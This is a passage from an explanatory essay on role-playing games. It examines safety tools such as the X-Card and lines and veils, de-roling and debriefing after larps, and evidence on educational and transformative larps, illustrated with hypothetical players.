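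Koljonen has never heard of one very sensitive person forcing everybody else to tone down their play, though some players fear this. She thinks embarrassed players are much more likely to stay away from the scene. If people resent a player for using a signal that the rules allow, she blames the organisers for choosing the wrong players or the wrong rules. She accepts that some larps exist for their intense scenes, and in those she would use the lookdown only for leaving. Someone who walked in on the bishop's interrogation and disliked it could then leave, but couldn't make Marta stop shouting.

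Koljonen says she has consistently found that players become braver once they know they can leave. Brown reports that many players felt safer with strangers at New World Magischola than they did in everyday life. Both are describing their own designs, and neither compared them with a similar larp without the signals. Bowman argues in an interview on the podcast Dice Exploder that no tool can guarantee safety and that building a good community matters at least as much. Oskar is more likely to turn his thumb down if he has seen someone else leave a scene on Friday and get a friendly nod at breakfast.

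## Do tabletop groups need safety tools?

Larpers need special signals partly because speaking as themselves disrupts the scene for everyone nearby. Tabletop players routinely speak as themselves during play, so a player who feels queasy at the game master's description of a wound can just say so. Many players therefore see no point in special tools, but others feel uneasy at a table without them.

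Suppose Anna is planning a one-evening horror game. The characters shelter from a storm in a lighthouse and gradually discover that the keeper has drowned his two children. There are rats in the walls, the cellar is flooding, and something wet is breathing behind a locked door. The players are Tom, Petra and Daniel, who have played with Anna for years, and Nadia, who answered a notice in a games shop.

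### Before the game

A session zero is a meeting where the group agrees on what kind of game to play. d20 Radio's *Etiquette & Protocol* mentions questions such as which genres people like, whether they want action or intrigue, and which characters will work. Many groups now also discuss upsetting content. At Anna's session zero, Petra turns out to have expected a comedy about ghost hunters. Daniel, who has a new baby, asks that no child be harmed in the story, so Anna makes the keeper's two brothers the victims.

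Daniel has drawn a line. Ron Edwards introduced the terms "lines" and "veils" in *Sex and Sorcery* (2003), a supplement to his game *Sorcerer*. A line marks what may not happen in the game at all, while a veil covers events that happen but aren't described. In his example of a veil, a player announces that his character is taking a demon into an alley for sex, the game master nods, and play resumes when the two come out. If Petra doesn't want to hear what the keeper does with his knife, Anna can likewise have a door close and resume play when it opens.

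Edwards admitted to having "no handy list of skills and techniques". He suggested trying a short, low-risk game first, and thought the most sensitive person in the group should set the line. The practice of asking each player for their lines and veils before play came later. White (2020), in *The Discourse of Player Safety in the Forge Diaspora, 2003-2013*, quotes a player who liked the concept but disliked the practice. This player thought people don't know exactly where their lines are until somebody crosses one, so they rule out far more than they need to and end up with "trenches".

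People may also mean different things by the same words. In *Safety Tools for Simulations and Role-Playing Games*, John Stavropoulos, who organises role-playing events in New York, describes a player who asked for no non-consensual sex in a silly comedy game and then had her character try to assault somebody. She had meant only that it shouldn't happen to her own character. Femia (2025), in *Uninformed Consent in TTRPGs*, imagines a player who asks for no gore and a game master who loves horror films. The game master describes an arrow going through an arm and blood running down the sleeve, which he or she doesn't consider gore, and the player feels sick and betrayed.

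A consent checklist makes such requests more specific. The best-known one is in *Consent in Gaming*, a free 2019 guide by Reynolds and Germain. According to Gnome Stew's *Consent in Gaming Review*, the form has space for the game's theme and its "rating", followed by topics that each player marks red, yellow or green. Red means the player doesn't want the topic in the game, and yellow means it may come up without much detail. The topics range from spiders to tornadoes and self-harm, and players can add their own. Tom would feel silly telling his friends that he can't bear rats, but he can write it on a form, and Anna can then fill the walls with crabs instead.

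Some game masters simply ask players what to leave out. In an EN World forum thread about the guide *Consent in Gaming*, one describes a player who didn't want to see children harmed in a vampire game. The game master had planned a vampire who fed on children, and made him feed on victims of domestic abuse instead. Nobody at that table minded, but the change shows how easily a game master can replace one painful subject with another.

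### During the game

Nadia has marked both drowning and the death of a parent green. Then Anna starts to imitate the breathing behind the door. Nadia's father, who died of pneumonia in the spring, breathed like that in his last week. She hadn't thought of the breathing when she filled in the form, and no form would have listed it. Stavropoulos gives an example from his own life. After a terrible car accident, certain kinds of snowstorm upset him, but cars don't.

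He published the X-Card in 2013 for moments like this. The person running the game draws an X on an index card, puts it in the middle of the table, and says that anyone who is uncomfortable can lift or tap it. The group then edits out whatever prompted the tap, and nobody has to explain. If nobody can tell what the tap was about, the game master or a close friend takes the player aside to ask. The current version of the facilitator's introductory speech adds that anyone can call a break and talk privately, and asks whether everybody consents to the card or would rather use another tool.

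So Nadia taps the card, Anna changes the breathing to scratching, and Daniel's character is creeping towards the door again ten seconds later.

Stavropoulos considers the speech more important than the card because it establishes that the players matter more than the game. He often uses the card on himself early in a session, such as when he gets carried away describing a fight, to show that using it is not a big deal. Like Koljonen with the tap-out, he wants people to use it for small things too. Players have tapped it when a character was smoking and one of them was trying to quit, and when somebody put funny elves into a realistic horror game.

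The *Script Change RPG Toolbox*, which Sheldon (2013) kept revising until 2023, borrows its terms from video players. Its core tools are rewind, fast forward and pause. Nadia could ask to rewind and replay the moment without the breathing, fast forward past the locked door, or pause for a glass of water. If people want a scene but find it difficult, the group can play it slowly, or "frame-by-frame", and hold a "wrap meeting" afterwards. Anna learns more from these words than from a tap. A podcaster who uses the toolbox says that players still struggle to take control of a scene unless the group has established that nobody will judge them for it.

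If Nadia is already crying too hard to reach for the card, editing the story won't help her much. Stavropoulos writes that the group then has to look after the person and forget about the game. The card also does little about Daniel, who has been talking over Nadia all evening, since his behaviour isn't part of the story. The convention Conpulsion has a variant for such problems, called *T Cards*. The T stands for "time out", and tapping the card calls a break so that the table can discuss distressing content or how people are treating each other.

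### Playing with strangers

The X-Card came out of convention games, where people play with whoever else turns up. Stavropoulos told White that he created it after surveying convention attendees. When players raised a concern, the game master decided how seriously to take it, and sometimes ignored it. With the card on the table, a newcomer has as much power to remove something from the game as the person who wrote the adventure.

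Tapping the card also removes an ambiguity that alibi creates. When a character says "no", the others may wonder whether the player is enjoying the scene, but a tap comes from the player, not the character. A game master as determined as the one in *Far Verona* might have ignored a tap, but he could hardly have claimed to misunderstand it.

Supporters also say that distress is often impossible to predict. In the comments on EN World's *RPG Evolution*, a game master recalls handing out zombie miniatures at DragonCon, a large American convention. One young man vomited into the bin before the game master had explained the X-Card. The game master gave him a plain pawn instead, and he soon recovered and didn't mind the others keeping their zombies. Nobody could have foreseen his reaction, but the game master resolved the problem with ordinary kindness, without using the X-Card.

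Many critics of safety tools think that kindness and conversation are enough. White notes that most posters in one hostile Reddit thread assumed a stable group of friends, while Stavropoulos was thinking of conventions, so the two sides were partly arguing about different kinds of groups. Chaosium, which publishes the horror game *Call of Cthulhu*, offers printable X-Cards and recommends them especially for conventions and shops.

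The critics are right that Anna, Tom, Petra and Daniel need a card less than four strangers would. They can read each other's faces, and a friend who says "not the rats, please" has used a good safety tool. Meguey Baker, a designer who took part in the early debates, told White that the original safety tool is noticing that your friends are uncomfortable and caring about them more than the story. But some things are harder to say to friends. Tom had known Anna for years and still brought up the broken window only through a wounded climber.

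### Vetoes and false assurance

The argument over safety tools has sometimes been hostile. White reports that one game master slammed a torn-up X-Card down in front of a convention organiser, and that a prominent member of The Forge tore one up in front of Stavropoulos. Stavropoulos has also received threats, including one to chop off his hands. Opponents' bad behaviour isn't evidence that the tools work, however, and some objections to them are reasonable.

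One objection is that a single player gets a veto. A critic in the same EN World thread, *Consent in Gaming*, complains that the checklist has far too many items, including thirst, that it leaves no room for debate, and that it is open to abuse. For example, Daniel could tap the card whenever his character was about to lose a fight. Even an honest request may not suit the game. If Nadia couldn't stand any mention of the sea, Anna would have to cut most of her lighthouse scenario, and it would be kinder to tell Nadia that this game isn't right for her. Another poster in the thread suggests that game masters in public games announce their content in advance, so people can decide whether to play before giving up an evening.

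In 2013, the designer Vincent Baker objected that a competent designer has already put something like an X-Card into the rules or left it out for good reason. He also worried that adding one might provoke players and make the game less safe. Stavropoulos replied that every bad example he had heard was theoretical. Baker has since told White that he has "completely reversed" his position and now values tools that players can carry from one game to the next.

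His old worry still deserves attention, because supporters of safety tools also expect players to go further with them than without them. Stavropoulos grants that people may play more intensely when they know anyone can stop them, though he has rarely seen it. Koljonen reports that larpers become braver once they know they can leave. Whether going further is courageous or careless depends on what the players do and on whether the person affected would actually tap the card.

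Nadia might not use the X-Card, for the same reasons that keep larpers from calling "cut". The card can then do harm by reassuring everyone else, and a group that treats silence as consent would be better off without it. Anna, for example, may stop watching Nadia's face because she is relying on the card. Stavropoulos warns against this and says that nobody should answer a later complaint with "but you didn't use the X-Card".

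### Stopping without a reason

Other critics want the group to talk more when somebody stops the game. Haarman (2025), in *Special Issue on Consent in Analog Role-Playing Games*, describes the Luxton Technique, in which players discuss traumatic material openly as it comes up. The technique arose partly because one player found the X-Card and lines and veils distressing in themselves and wouldn't play at tables that used them. P. H. Lee, who wrote about it in 2017, thought the "no questions asked" rule resembled the way abusers silence people. Meguey Baker agrees, and compares a group that deletes a scene and carries on to a family that hides abuse and expects everyone to act as though nothing happened. She recommends Script Change instead.

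This objection is serious because it comes from people the card is meant to protect. Nadia might want to say, "My dad breathed like that," and have everybody put down their dice for a minute. If Anna switches to scratching and hurries on, Nadia may feel that she has been a nuisance. The X-Card allows her to explain if she wishes, but a quick edit makes it awkward to start talking about a death.

On the other hand, Nadia has known these people for two hours. If she must give a reason before Anna will stop, she has to either keep listening to the breathing or tell four near-strangers about her father. They would also judge whether her reason was good enough, which would be worse for a player whose reason seemed less respectable or was hard to put into words. Players shouldn't have to explain themselves before the game stops. Anna can stop first, then perhaps call a break and quietly ask Nadia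 whether she would like to talk, play on or go home. Stavropoulos accepts that the card itself can distress people, so he now has facilitators ask for consent to it and offer alternatives.

### What researchers have counted

In the widest survey of opinion, Bowman and Hugaas analysed 79 popular and 26 scholarly texts on psychological safety, mostly from Nordic larp and neighbouring communities. They argue that such safety is a perception rather than a fact, so the same measure can reassure one player and unsettle another, who may become afraid to do anything in case it causes harm. They also sort play by risk into a comfort zone, a zone of challenge and a zone near a player's hard limits. They point out that even a calm scene in which a character mentions a dead parent can move a player from the comfort zone to near their limits.

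Bowman and Hugaas focus on writers who put players' psychological safety above rules and immersion, and they say that they belong to the communities they describe. Their analysis is a good guide to how supporters of safety tools disagree, for instance about whether responsibility lies with the player, the group, the organiser or the designer. It can't show how many role-players share these views, or whether the tools work.

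Femia collected 303 stories about "nightmare game masters" from Reddit. In 76, the group had communicated its expectations poorly. Only seven of those 76 mentioned that the group had discussed players' safety, and three mentioned that it had used safety tools. In 133 stories, the game master was a stranger or a casual acquaintance. In 24, the players worried that complaining would ruin the game. Players found 132 game masters controlling, but Femia judged that 58 of them hadn't meant to upset anyone.

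These numbers fit the supporters' view that newcomers don't know what they have agreed to and don't dare to object. But people post on a forum for horror stories when a session has gone badly, and they usually leave out the game master's side. Femia has no comparable collection of stories about good sessions, and acknowledges that few posters said whether their group used safety tools. Three mentions in 76 stories therefore don't show that tools would have helped, and groups whose sessions go well may hardly use them either.

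Femia recommends that players ask a prospective game master detailed questions and play one trial session before committing to a campaign. This seems sensible, but the only group in the sample that held a trial session still had a terrible experience.

Neither study measures how many groups use safety tools or compares groups that use them with groups that don't. In an editorial sympathetic to the tools, Haarman writes that the question of whether they can limit harm "remains unanswered". She compares them to the scaffolding round a building, which can't guarantee that nobody gets hurt. She adds that when a game without such structure does no harm, this is probably due to luck and circumstance. That may be true for strangers, but when Anna's old friends have a good evening without a card, it is more likely because they know each other well.

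### What an experiment could settle

No amount of data would settle all of the disagreement, because players value different things. In 2006 the designer Ash Kreider was unhappy that a campaign had ended in violence between the players' characters, but felt that ruling it out would have been cheating, because Kreider had wanted an open outcome. Kreider has since become a strong advocate of safety tools. Another player would happily give up that openness so that Nadia can join in. Researchers might find out how much less frightening a lighthouse is with an X-Card on the table, but they couldn't tell Anna how much fright to give up for a newcomer.

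Other disputed claims are about what people do, and a convention could test them. The organisers could run the lighthouse adventure at sixty tables, announce its content to everyone, and divide the tables at random into three groups of twenty. The first group would get the speech and the card, the second would get a speech inviting people to speak up but no card, and the third would start with the usual introductions. Everyone would be free to leave. The next day, each player would report privately whether they had wanted something to stop, whether they had done anything about it, and how scary the game had been.

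If Vincent Baker's old worry was right, more players at the tables with cards should report that somebody went too far. If critics are right that cards give false assurance, game masters at those tables should miss more of the players who were upset but said nothing. If players spoke up just as often after a speech without a card, Stavropoulos would be right that the speech matters more. A separate trial with established groups would be needed before anyone advised Anna's friends on whether to use cards.

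## How do players leave a character behind?

Petra has played Sir Odo since Friday evening. When the organisers end the larp on Sunday afternoon, she is still wearing his sword belt and standing beside Oskar, whose raider character she locked in a cellar. Many players need only a shower and a noisy dinner to feel like themselves again. Others use de-roling, a procedure for putting a character aside, or a debrief, a structured conversation about what happened.

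### Laying down the sword belt

The term "de-roling" comes from dramatherapy and psychodrama, in which patients act out scenes with a therapist's guidance. Gualeni, Vella and Harrington (2017), in *De-Roling from Experiences and Identities in Virtual Worlds*, explain that therapists use it to help patients gain distance from a role, talk about it, and recover from the strain of playing it. Few stage actors learn to de-role. The theatre scholar Sally Bailey has known actors who became depressed or drank heavily after intense roles, and she blames poor de-roling, though the drinking may have had other causes. TheatreArtLife (2024) advises actors to put their props back, take off their costumes and use one another's real names.

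Sarah Lynne Bowman and Evan Torner described what larpers do to leave a character behind in an essay on "post-larp depression". In a typical session, Marta, who played the bishop, might gather everyone in a circle, and Petra, who played Sir Odo, might unbuckle her sword belt and lay it in the middle. Dramatherapists have patients remove masks and costumes for the same reason, to make them aware that they are returning to ordinary life. The belt has also been pulling at Petra's hip all weekend, so she may stop walking like Sir Odo once she takes it off.

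Petra then says goodbye to Sir Odo, aloud or in a letter. In an essay for By Night Studios, Bowman compares larp to rituals, which have a phase of preparation, the ritual itself and a return to ordinary life. She argues that rituals work best when participants mark each phase clearly. The goodbye marks the return. If Petra means to play Sir Odo again next spring, she can say goodbye for now.

Next the player says, "I was Sir Odo. I'm Petra." The others need to hear this as much as she does, since they have spent two days getting out of Sir Odo's way. From now on everyone says "Sir Odo locked him up" instead of "I locked you up", to remind themselves that the characters did these things.

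Finally, each player names one quality of the character to keep and one to leave behind. Petra wants to keep Sir Odo's patience and leave his contempt. Until now she has been separating herself from him, but here she assumes that she has already taken on some of his qualities, and tries to choose which ones to keep.

### Does de-roling work?

These reasons are sensible, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares role-players who de-role with those who don't. Writers on the subject mostly repeat one another. Gualeni and colleagues and Nerdist's *The Role of Communication in Securing Mental Comfort During LARP* both quote Bowman and Torner's list of techniques, but the list only describes what some larpers do. Leonard and Thurman, in *Bleed-out on the Brain*, call de-roling and debriefing "vital" for managing bleed-out. On de-roling, they cite Gualeni and colleagues, who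 only hypothesized that players need it more when they have invested more in a role.

Psychologists have tested actions similar to two of the steps. In 2014, Ethan Kross and colleagues found that people about to give a speech were less distressed if they thought about their feelings using their own name instead of "I". In 2010, Xiuping Li, Liyuan Wei and Dilip Soman had people write about a decision they regretted, and those who sealed the page in an envelope felt better than those who handed it in unsealed. Sealing an envelope is a little like laying a belt in a circle. But these were short laboratory tasks, and none of the participants had just spent a weekend playing a character.

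Asking players what to keep from a character and what to leave behind has the least evidence behind it. Ida could announce that she was leaving her feelings for Jonas in the circle and still look for him at breakfast. The question might at least help her notice those feelings.

Players may also recover simply with time. Gualeni and colleagues report that several airlines make pilots wait for a set period after simulator training before they fly, because their balance can be off for hours. If Petra no longer walks like Sir Odo by Tuesday, saying goodbye to him may not be the reason. Still, de-roling takes ten minutes and causes only mild embarrassment, so organisers can reasonably offer it without proof that it works, provided they don't promise that it prevents bleed.

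### Two minutes each

After a game, players left to themselves tell war stories about the funny and thrilling moments. Bowman's *LARP and Debriefing* (2014) treats these as healthy, because they turn a confusing weekend into a story that players can look back on with some detachment. But if everyone is laughing about the hat worn by the game's bishop, a player will find it hard to mention that the bishop's speech reminded him of a death in his family. Organisers hold a debrief partly to give him the chance.

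Bowman describes a discussion format that worked well after three-day larps. Groups of three to six players talk over dinner for two hours, and attendance is optional. For a round or two, each player describes their most intense emotional experience, and in the last round they describe their happiest moment. A moderator keeps time, cuts long anecdotes short and lets anyone pass. The others listen without commenting and save complaints about the rules for another time. Organisers are often too busy to moderate, so Bowman suggests finding someone else who has led group exercises.

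Other larps start the discussion after the game in smaller groups. After the American run of *Mad About the Boy*, a Norwegian larp, players talked in pairs, then in small groups, then in larger ones and finally all together, over a couple of hours. This suits people who would tell one person about a bad moment but not a group of forty. Players also formed groups of three, whose members swapped email addresses and agreed to be available for serious conversations later.

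Tabletop players step out of character throughout a game, so most need less help at the end than live-action players do. For those who want help, aryl-ether's *Brief Debrief* offers a short tool that works for both single games and campaigns. As a neurodivergent person, aryl-ether sometimes struggles to name good and bad experiences on the spot. Moderators could help by sharing the questions in advance.

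### Sitting next to the enemy

Larpers disagree about whether players whose characters were enemies should debrief together. Oskar may speak more freely about the cellar if Petra and Marta aren't listening. But if all three debrief together, Marta may learn that he enjoyed the shouting and hated the talk of hanging, and Oskar may learn that Petra spared him because he looked cold. Starting in small groups and then combining them, as the players of *Mad About the Boy* did, lets him decide how much to say in each group.

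Bowman and Torner's list also includes talking out of character with everyone one has met in character. This matters most for players who know each other only as enemies in the game. Leonard and Thurman suggest that such players cooperate during de-roling, which they expect to release oxytocin and so restore trust. The oxytocin explanation is shaky, but a shared task such as taking down a tent is a pleasant way for players to find out that a former enemy isn't angry with them.

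Moderators usually ask players to keep to the third person, as in "my character was frightened when your character screamed at her". That works for the cellar scene, but it would be a bad rule for the woman in the court larp, because the chancellor's joke was about her own body. If a moderator made her say that her character felt humiliated, the man who played the chancellor would keep his alibi for the act it excuses least. Bowman's essay for By Night Studios treats direct talks between the people in a conflict as a separate practice from debriefing, with a mediator if they want one. The woman needs a talk like that, and a debriefing round of two-minute turns can't replace it.

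### When the attacker needs a hug

People who had played Wrigstad's game about a rape told Montola about debriefing. One group talked for ten or fifteen minutes immediately after the session, and again ten hours later. A man who had played an attacker said that the first conversation let them relax because they could see that everyone was all right, and that by the second they had had time to think and could make better sense of their experiences. He was sure they would have coped worse without either.

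The player of another attacker noticed that most of the care went to the victim's player. He needed care too, but felt so guilty that he found it hard to ask. A third man wanted a hug, but not from anyone there, so he kept his distance. The designer Maury Brown uses the term "moral hangover" for the bad feelings that can follow playing a villain, according to Tampere University's *Post-Play Activities as Part of Larp Design*.

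People naturally comfort the player whose character suffered, even when someone else in the room feels worse. If a moderator gives everyone a turn, a player who feels guilty doesn't have to decide whether he deserves one. The man who wanted a hug from someone else might have been better off with a quiet place to make a phone call.

The player who hated *The Journey* had no debrief, for practical reasons, and regretted not having one. A debrief might have helped, but it couldn't have prevented his bad experience, which began during the game. Several players wanted to talk to an outsider, and many found that Montola's interview let them do so. But most of those who answered by email had to take several breaks because the questions exhausted them.

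### The Monday after

On the Monday morning after a larp, Petra bursts into tears at a bus stop. Larpers call this the post-larp blues or "post-larp depression", though it isn't a medical diagnosis. These terms cover several kinds of unhappiness, and what helps with one may not help with another.

If Petra still feels Sir Odo's grief for his brother, it makes sense for her to write about Odo or talk to someone who was at the game. If she skipped the de-roling on Sunday, she might also do it now.

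The player may just be exhausted after three short nights and hours of standing in the cold. If so, she needs food and sleep, and a long emotional conversation late on Sunday night would have been the wrong response. She should also wait until at least Wednesday before resigning from her job.

She may also miss the other players. All weekend people were pleased to see her when she walked into a room, and today nobody in the office looks up. A call with them on Wednesday or a dinner the following week might help. Saying goodbye to Sir Odo won't, because he isn't the one she misses. If she is lonely most weeks, the larp may only have made her notice her loneliness, and she needs company closer to home.

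There is some reason to think that these causes are separate. People describe a similar slump after conventions where they didn't play a character, so losing a character can't explain all of it. Losing a community can't explain all of it either. Gfinity Esports' *New Study Labels RPG Players “Most Susceptible” to Post-Game Depression* reports on video-game players who kept thinking about a game they had finished and found it hard to accept that it was over. Someone who played alone has no community to lose, so the end of a story can probably cause a slump by itself. It is unknown how many larpers have each kind of blues.

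Bowman writes that groups can often avoid old grudges, departures and post-larp depression by making room for players to share their feelings. That is plausible for grudges, but sharing feelings doesn't make up for lost sleep. What cheers Petra up may help her work out why she feels low. If two good nights' sleep are enough, she was tired, and if a message from Oskar helps, she was probably missing people. If she still feels low most of the day, every day, after two weeks, she should see a doctor, whatever the cause.

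### Should everyone have to talk?

Some larpers dislike debriefs. According to Bowman, they may prefer to work through their feelings alone, resent others reinterpreting their experience, or think a few unhappy players colour the whole event. Brown's list of post-larp activities includes one called "Leave Me Alone". Bowman replies that good moderation solves most of these problems. Bowman wants players to be free to opt out but "highly encouraged" to take part.

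The results of medical trials are a reason to encourage post-game debriefs less. In 2002, Suzanna Rose, Jonathan Bisson and colleagues reviewed fifteen trials of psychological debriefing for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Victims of accidents, assaults and other traumas had a single session soon afterwards, in which someone helped them go over what had happened and how it felt. They were no less likely to develop post-traumatic stress disorder than people who had no session.

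Debriefing may even have left some trauma victims worse off. In a trial with burn patients, 26 per cent of those who were debriefed had post-traumatic stress disorder thirteen months later, compared with 9 per cent of the others, although the debriefed patients had also had worse burns. In another trial, among road-accident victims who were very distressed at the start, those who were debriefed were still distressed three years later, while those who weren't had recovered. The reviewers concluded that compulsory debriefing of trauma victims should stop.

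A larp debrief differs from these sessions. "Debriefing" is a loose term, and Brodie Atwater consulted a range of academic definitions to put larp debriefs in context in the journal issue *Role-playing and Simulation in Education* (2016). Unlike the burn patients, Petra and Oskar chose their experience, and few larpers come home traumatised. Larpers also talk in a group with people who shared the experience, and their aim is often more modest than preventing a disorder, such as parting as friends. The trials didn't test whether debriefing helps with that.

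But some of the possible reasons for harm apply to larpers too. Going over a frightening event while still upset may fix it more firmly in memory, and Bowman's format starts by asking for the most intense moment. Leonard and Thurman point out that players use debriefs to work out together what their experiences meant. Petra may have enjoyed guarding the cellar but go home believing it was harrowing because five other people described it that way. For a player like the man whose larp brought back the real rape of a friend, a group exercise on Sunday evening could be too much too soon.

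Players' gratitude for a debrief doesn't prove that it helped them recover. When Amy Adler and colleagues tested group debriefing with American peacekeepers in 2008, it made little difference to their recovery, yet the soldiers liked it better than a class on managing stress. Montola's player may be right that his two debriefs were essential, but he would probably have felt better after ten hours anyway.

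So organisers have good reason to offer a debrief, but not to require one. They can still ask everyone to stay for five minutes to check that nobody is ill, that tired people aren't driving, and that players know who to call. After that, anyone should be able to leave as easily as they could leave a scene, without being told how important the debrief is.

A voluntary debrief may miss players like the man who felt too guilty to ask for care. An organiser can write to each player privately on Wednesday and ask how they are. A player like him could then answer without the rest of the group present, and anyone who is fine can ignore the message.

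## Can bleed be used to teach or change players?

When Petra chose Sir Odo's patience as the quality she wanted to keep, she was hoping for a useful kind of bleed-out. Some designers build whole larps to encourage it. Educational larps, or edu-larps, use play to teach a subject or a skill. Transformative larps are meant to change how players see themselves or how they act. Bowman and Hugaas, who work on transformative larps, recommend that designers state a goal, prepare the players for it, run the game, have the players reflect on it, and then help them integrate what they found into ordinary life. They don't expect a well-chosen character to change a player without these other steps.

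### From the docks to Thursday's meeting

Suppose Ida returns to the dockworkers' larp because she wants to learn to object when her manager is wrong. In a workshop beforehand, she describes two meetings where she kept quiet, and practises interrupting people. Her strike leader then contradicts the harbour owners for a whole weekend. Afterwards she works out that it mainly helped to start talking before she had a perfect sentence ready. She promises another player that she will raise one objection at her office's budget meeting on Thursday.

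Alibi makes the weekend easier by lowering what Hugaas calls "identity defence". Ida can try shouting at a harbour owner without first deciding whether she is the sort of person who shouts. If the strike leader sounds foolish, the players still have a good scene.

After the game, the same alibi can make it difficult for players to process what they experienced, as Bowman notes in *The Epiphany Experiment*. If Ida attributes the shouting to the strike leader she played, she can attribute the courage to the character too. A transformative larp therefore needs an alibi that is strong during play and weakens afterward.

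Bowman's essay is about *Epiphany*, a larp that she designed with Russ Murdock and Rebecca Roycroft and ran near Austin, Texas, in December 2017. The characters attended a spiritual retreat, where mentors led them through tarot readings, ecstatic dance and a conversation about death. Before the event, players filled out a long questionnaire about their own spiritual memories, beliefs and rituals, which then became part of their characters. The designers wanted bleed and scheduled time for reflection so that players could turn the bleed into insights or even plans.

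Bowman has often played healers with an unshakable faith in other people, which she struggles to keep in her own life. She writes that these characters taught her she could be such a person if she practised. Psychologists call this behavioural rehearsal: trying out a way of acting in a safe setting before using it elsewhere. Bowman says players' testimonials suggest *Epiphany* achieved its goals for some of them, though she is judging her own design.

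The full sequence also makes it hard to tell whether bleed contributes anything. If Ida speaks up on Thursday, the promise alone may have been enough. To find out, researchers would need a second group that attends the workshop and makes the promise but doesn't play the game.

### A school where every week is a game

Østerskov Efterskole, a Danish boarding school for teenagers, teaches through larp all year. *Because Normal Schools Are Kind of Boring* (Kotiranta, 2019) describes how two teams of teachers share the work. One team runs the current week's game while the other prepares the next and supervises the evenings. Pupils have about thirty lessons a week, and roughly half take place inside the game. The teachers choose the setting, such as ancient Rome.

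Scan Magazine's *Østerskov Efterskole* describes a week called Peace in Our Time, in which pupils form nine nations, each with a president and a finance minister, and meet in the United Nations to deal with a migrant crisis or climate change. In *At This Danish School, LARPing Is the Future of Education*, the headmaster, Mads Lunau, told VICE that pupils at ordinary schools work to please the teacher, which he considers a narrow motivation. A pupil playing a finance minister has a better reason to do her sums, because her nation needs the money.

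If Freja, a shy fifteen-year-old, plays that minister, she may understand by Friday what a budget deficit is. She may also have had a wonderful week, and six months later she may be more willing to speak in front of a class. A school could achieve any one of these outcomes without the other two, and only her greater willingness to speak needs bleed.

Kotiranta measured the first kind of result by giving the school's pupils two English tests about seven months apart and comparing the marks of those who took both.

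| Skill | Pupils compared | Improved | Got worse | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 43 | 35 | 5 | 0.69 |
| Listening | 45 | 26 | 13 | 0.41 |
| Writing | 40 | 21 | 11 | 0.31 |

By convention, an r of 0.3 is a medium effect and 0.5 a large one. But Kotiranta had no comparison school, and teenagers tend to improve at English over seven months anyway, especially if they watch films and play computer games in English. The five pupils he interviewed said they had learned different parts of the language in different places, both in and outside lessons. The writing result is also less reliable because at least a quarter of the pupils scored zero on the first writing test, and some of them may not have attempted it.

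A comparison school would be hard to find, because families choose Østerskov for particular reasons. DW's *Denmark* (2019) features Emma, a seventeen-year-old with dyslexia who had felt disadvantaged at a conventional school and hoped for a new start. A student with such hopes may work harder for a year at any new school.

### Learning more and enjoying it more

The strongest study of learning solves this problem by assigning students at random. Brom, Šisler and colleagues (2016), in *You Like It, You Learn It*, had 325 Czech high school and college students spend a day learning about European Union policy. Some played *Europe 2045*, a role-playing game in which each student represents a political project, such as liberalism or environmentalism, and negotiates to get the right policies adopted. Others held very similar debates, with the same materials, in a workshop without the game. (A few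 students who had to leave early went to the workshop, so the assignment was not perfectly random.)

The table shows how far the players outscored the workshop group, in standard deviations. A value of 0.33 means the difference was a third of the typical spread in scores.

| Test | Same day | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the policies discussed | 1.24 | 1.10 |
| How to negotiate | 0.46 | 0.47 |
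| The student's own political project | no difference | 0.35 |
| Content of one policy | 0.08 (could be chance) | 0.19 (could be chance) |
| All tests together | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The game helped students most with remembering what had come up and how to negotiate, and much less with knowing what a policy involved. Students also reported more positive feelings during the game, and when Brom and colleagues took these feelings into account, the players' advantage shrank by about half. Enjoyment may therefore have helped them learn, although learning well can also put people in a good mood. The game involved mild competition as well as role-play, and the researchers could not separate their effects. It made no difference whether students played on computers or on paper.

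Brom, Dobrovolný and colleagues (2019) later compared the effects of enjoying a lesson and enjoying the larp around it. In *It's Better to Enjoy Learning than Playing*, they put 128 young adults through a two-hour larp about a spaceship heading for an asteroid. Halfway through, the characters had a forty-minute lesson on the device that controls the ship's thrusters, and at the end they had nine minutes to rewire it. People who enjoyed the lesson tended to do well on the tests afterwards. Enjoying the larp helped much less, and only on questions that required applying the knowledge to new problems. About a fifth of the participants disliked learning this way.

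The researchers also gave the lesson without the larp to 48 people with similar educational backgrounds. This group learned about as much as the larpers, but over the next three weeks it lost more of its ability to solve new problems, a substantial difference of 0.67 standard deviations. However, the larpers had extra practice because they used their knowledge to save the ship, and extra practice slows forgetting whether or not people play a character. The researchers also didn't assign people to the two groups at random.

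In *Rewriting the Rules*, Hoke and Risk describe adding games to a history of science course with 312 students. The games included a re-enactment of Galileo's trial and a 1910s army intelligence test, during which the instructor used a drill sergeant's voice to tell everyone to hurry up. In surveys, students were slightly more satisfied with the lectures but felt more meaningfully involved in learning during the games. The surveys didn't measure whether they had learned more.

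These results support a modest use of larp in schools. Mochocki's *Edu-Larp as Revision of Subject-Matter Knowledge* recommends simple negotiation games that an average teacher can print out and run, mainly for revising a large unit the class has already studied. Larp suits revision because its clearest benefit is that people remember more a few weeks later.

### Playing towards freedom

Many players are more interested in who they might become than in remembering policies. The designer and scholar Jonaya Kemper developed the idea of emancipatory bleed after playing *Fortune & Felicity*, a larp inspired by Jane Austen's novels. Through this kind of bleed, players from marginalised groups can carry some of the freedom they experience as a character into their own lives. Kemper calls the deliberate pursuit of such experiences navigational play. It is a form of steering in which the player acts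 to pursue her own liberation rather than to improve the plot or meet a practical need.

Elias, a hypothetical player, is a gay man whose family refuses to meet his boyfriend. He signs up for a larp about a farming village and asks the organisers for a character who is about to marry another man, with the village's blessing. During the game he steers towards the moments he most wants, having his character ask his father for advice about the wedding and linger at the table when the old man gets up to make a toast. For the father's player this may be a pleasant scene about a nervous bridegroom, but Elias has never heard a father say such things to a gay son.

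Elias knows that his own father hasn't changed. But he may go home less inclined to blame himself, and also sadder, because he now knows in more detail what he is missing. He also depends on the other players. If they treat the wedding as a joke, they will be treating him just as he is treated at home.

The character needn't be happy for this to work. Josephine Baird, who played *Superrealism*, the larp without speech, describes how it brought up repressed grief connected with being queer. She wrote about it more than two years later. Lukka and colleagues treat the players' accounts as memories and interpretations, not exact records, and add that players go on making sense of such an experience long after the game. Baird's account is therefore worth taking seriously as a description of what the larp means to her now, but it can't show how much she changed during the game.

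### Does the change last?

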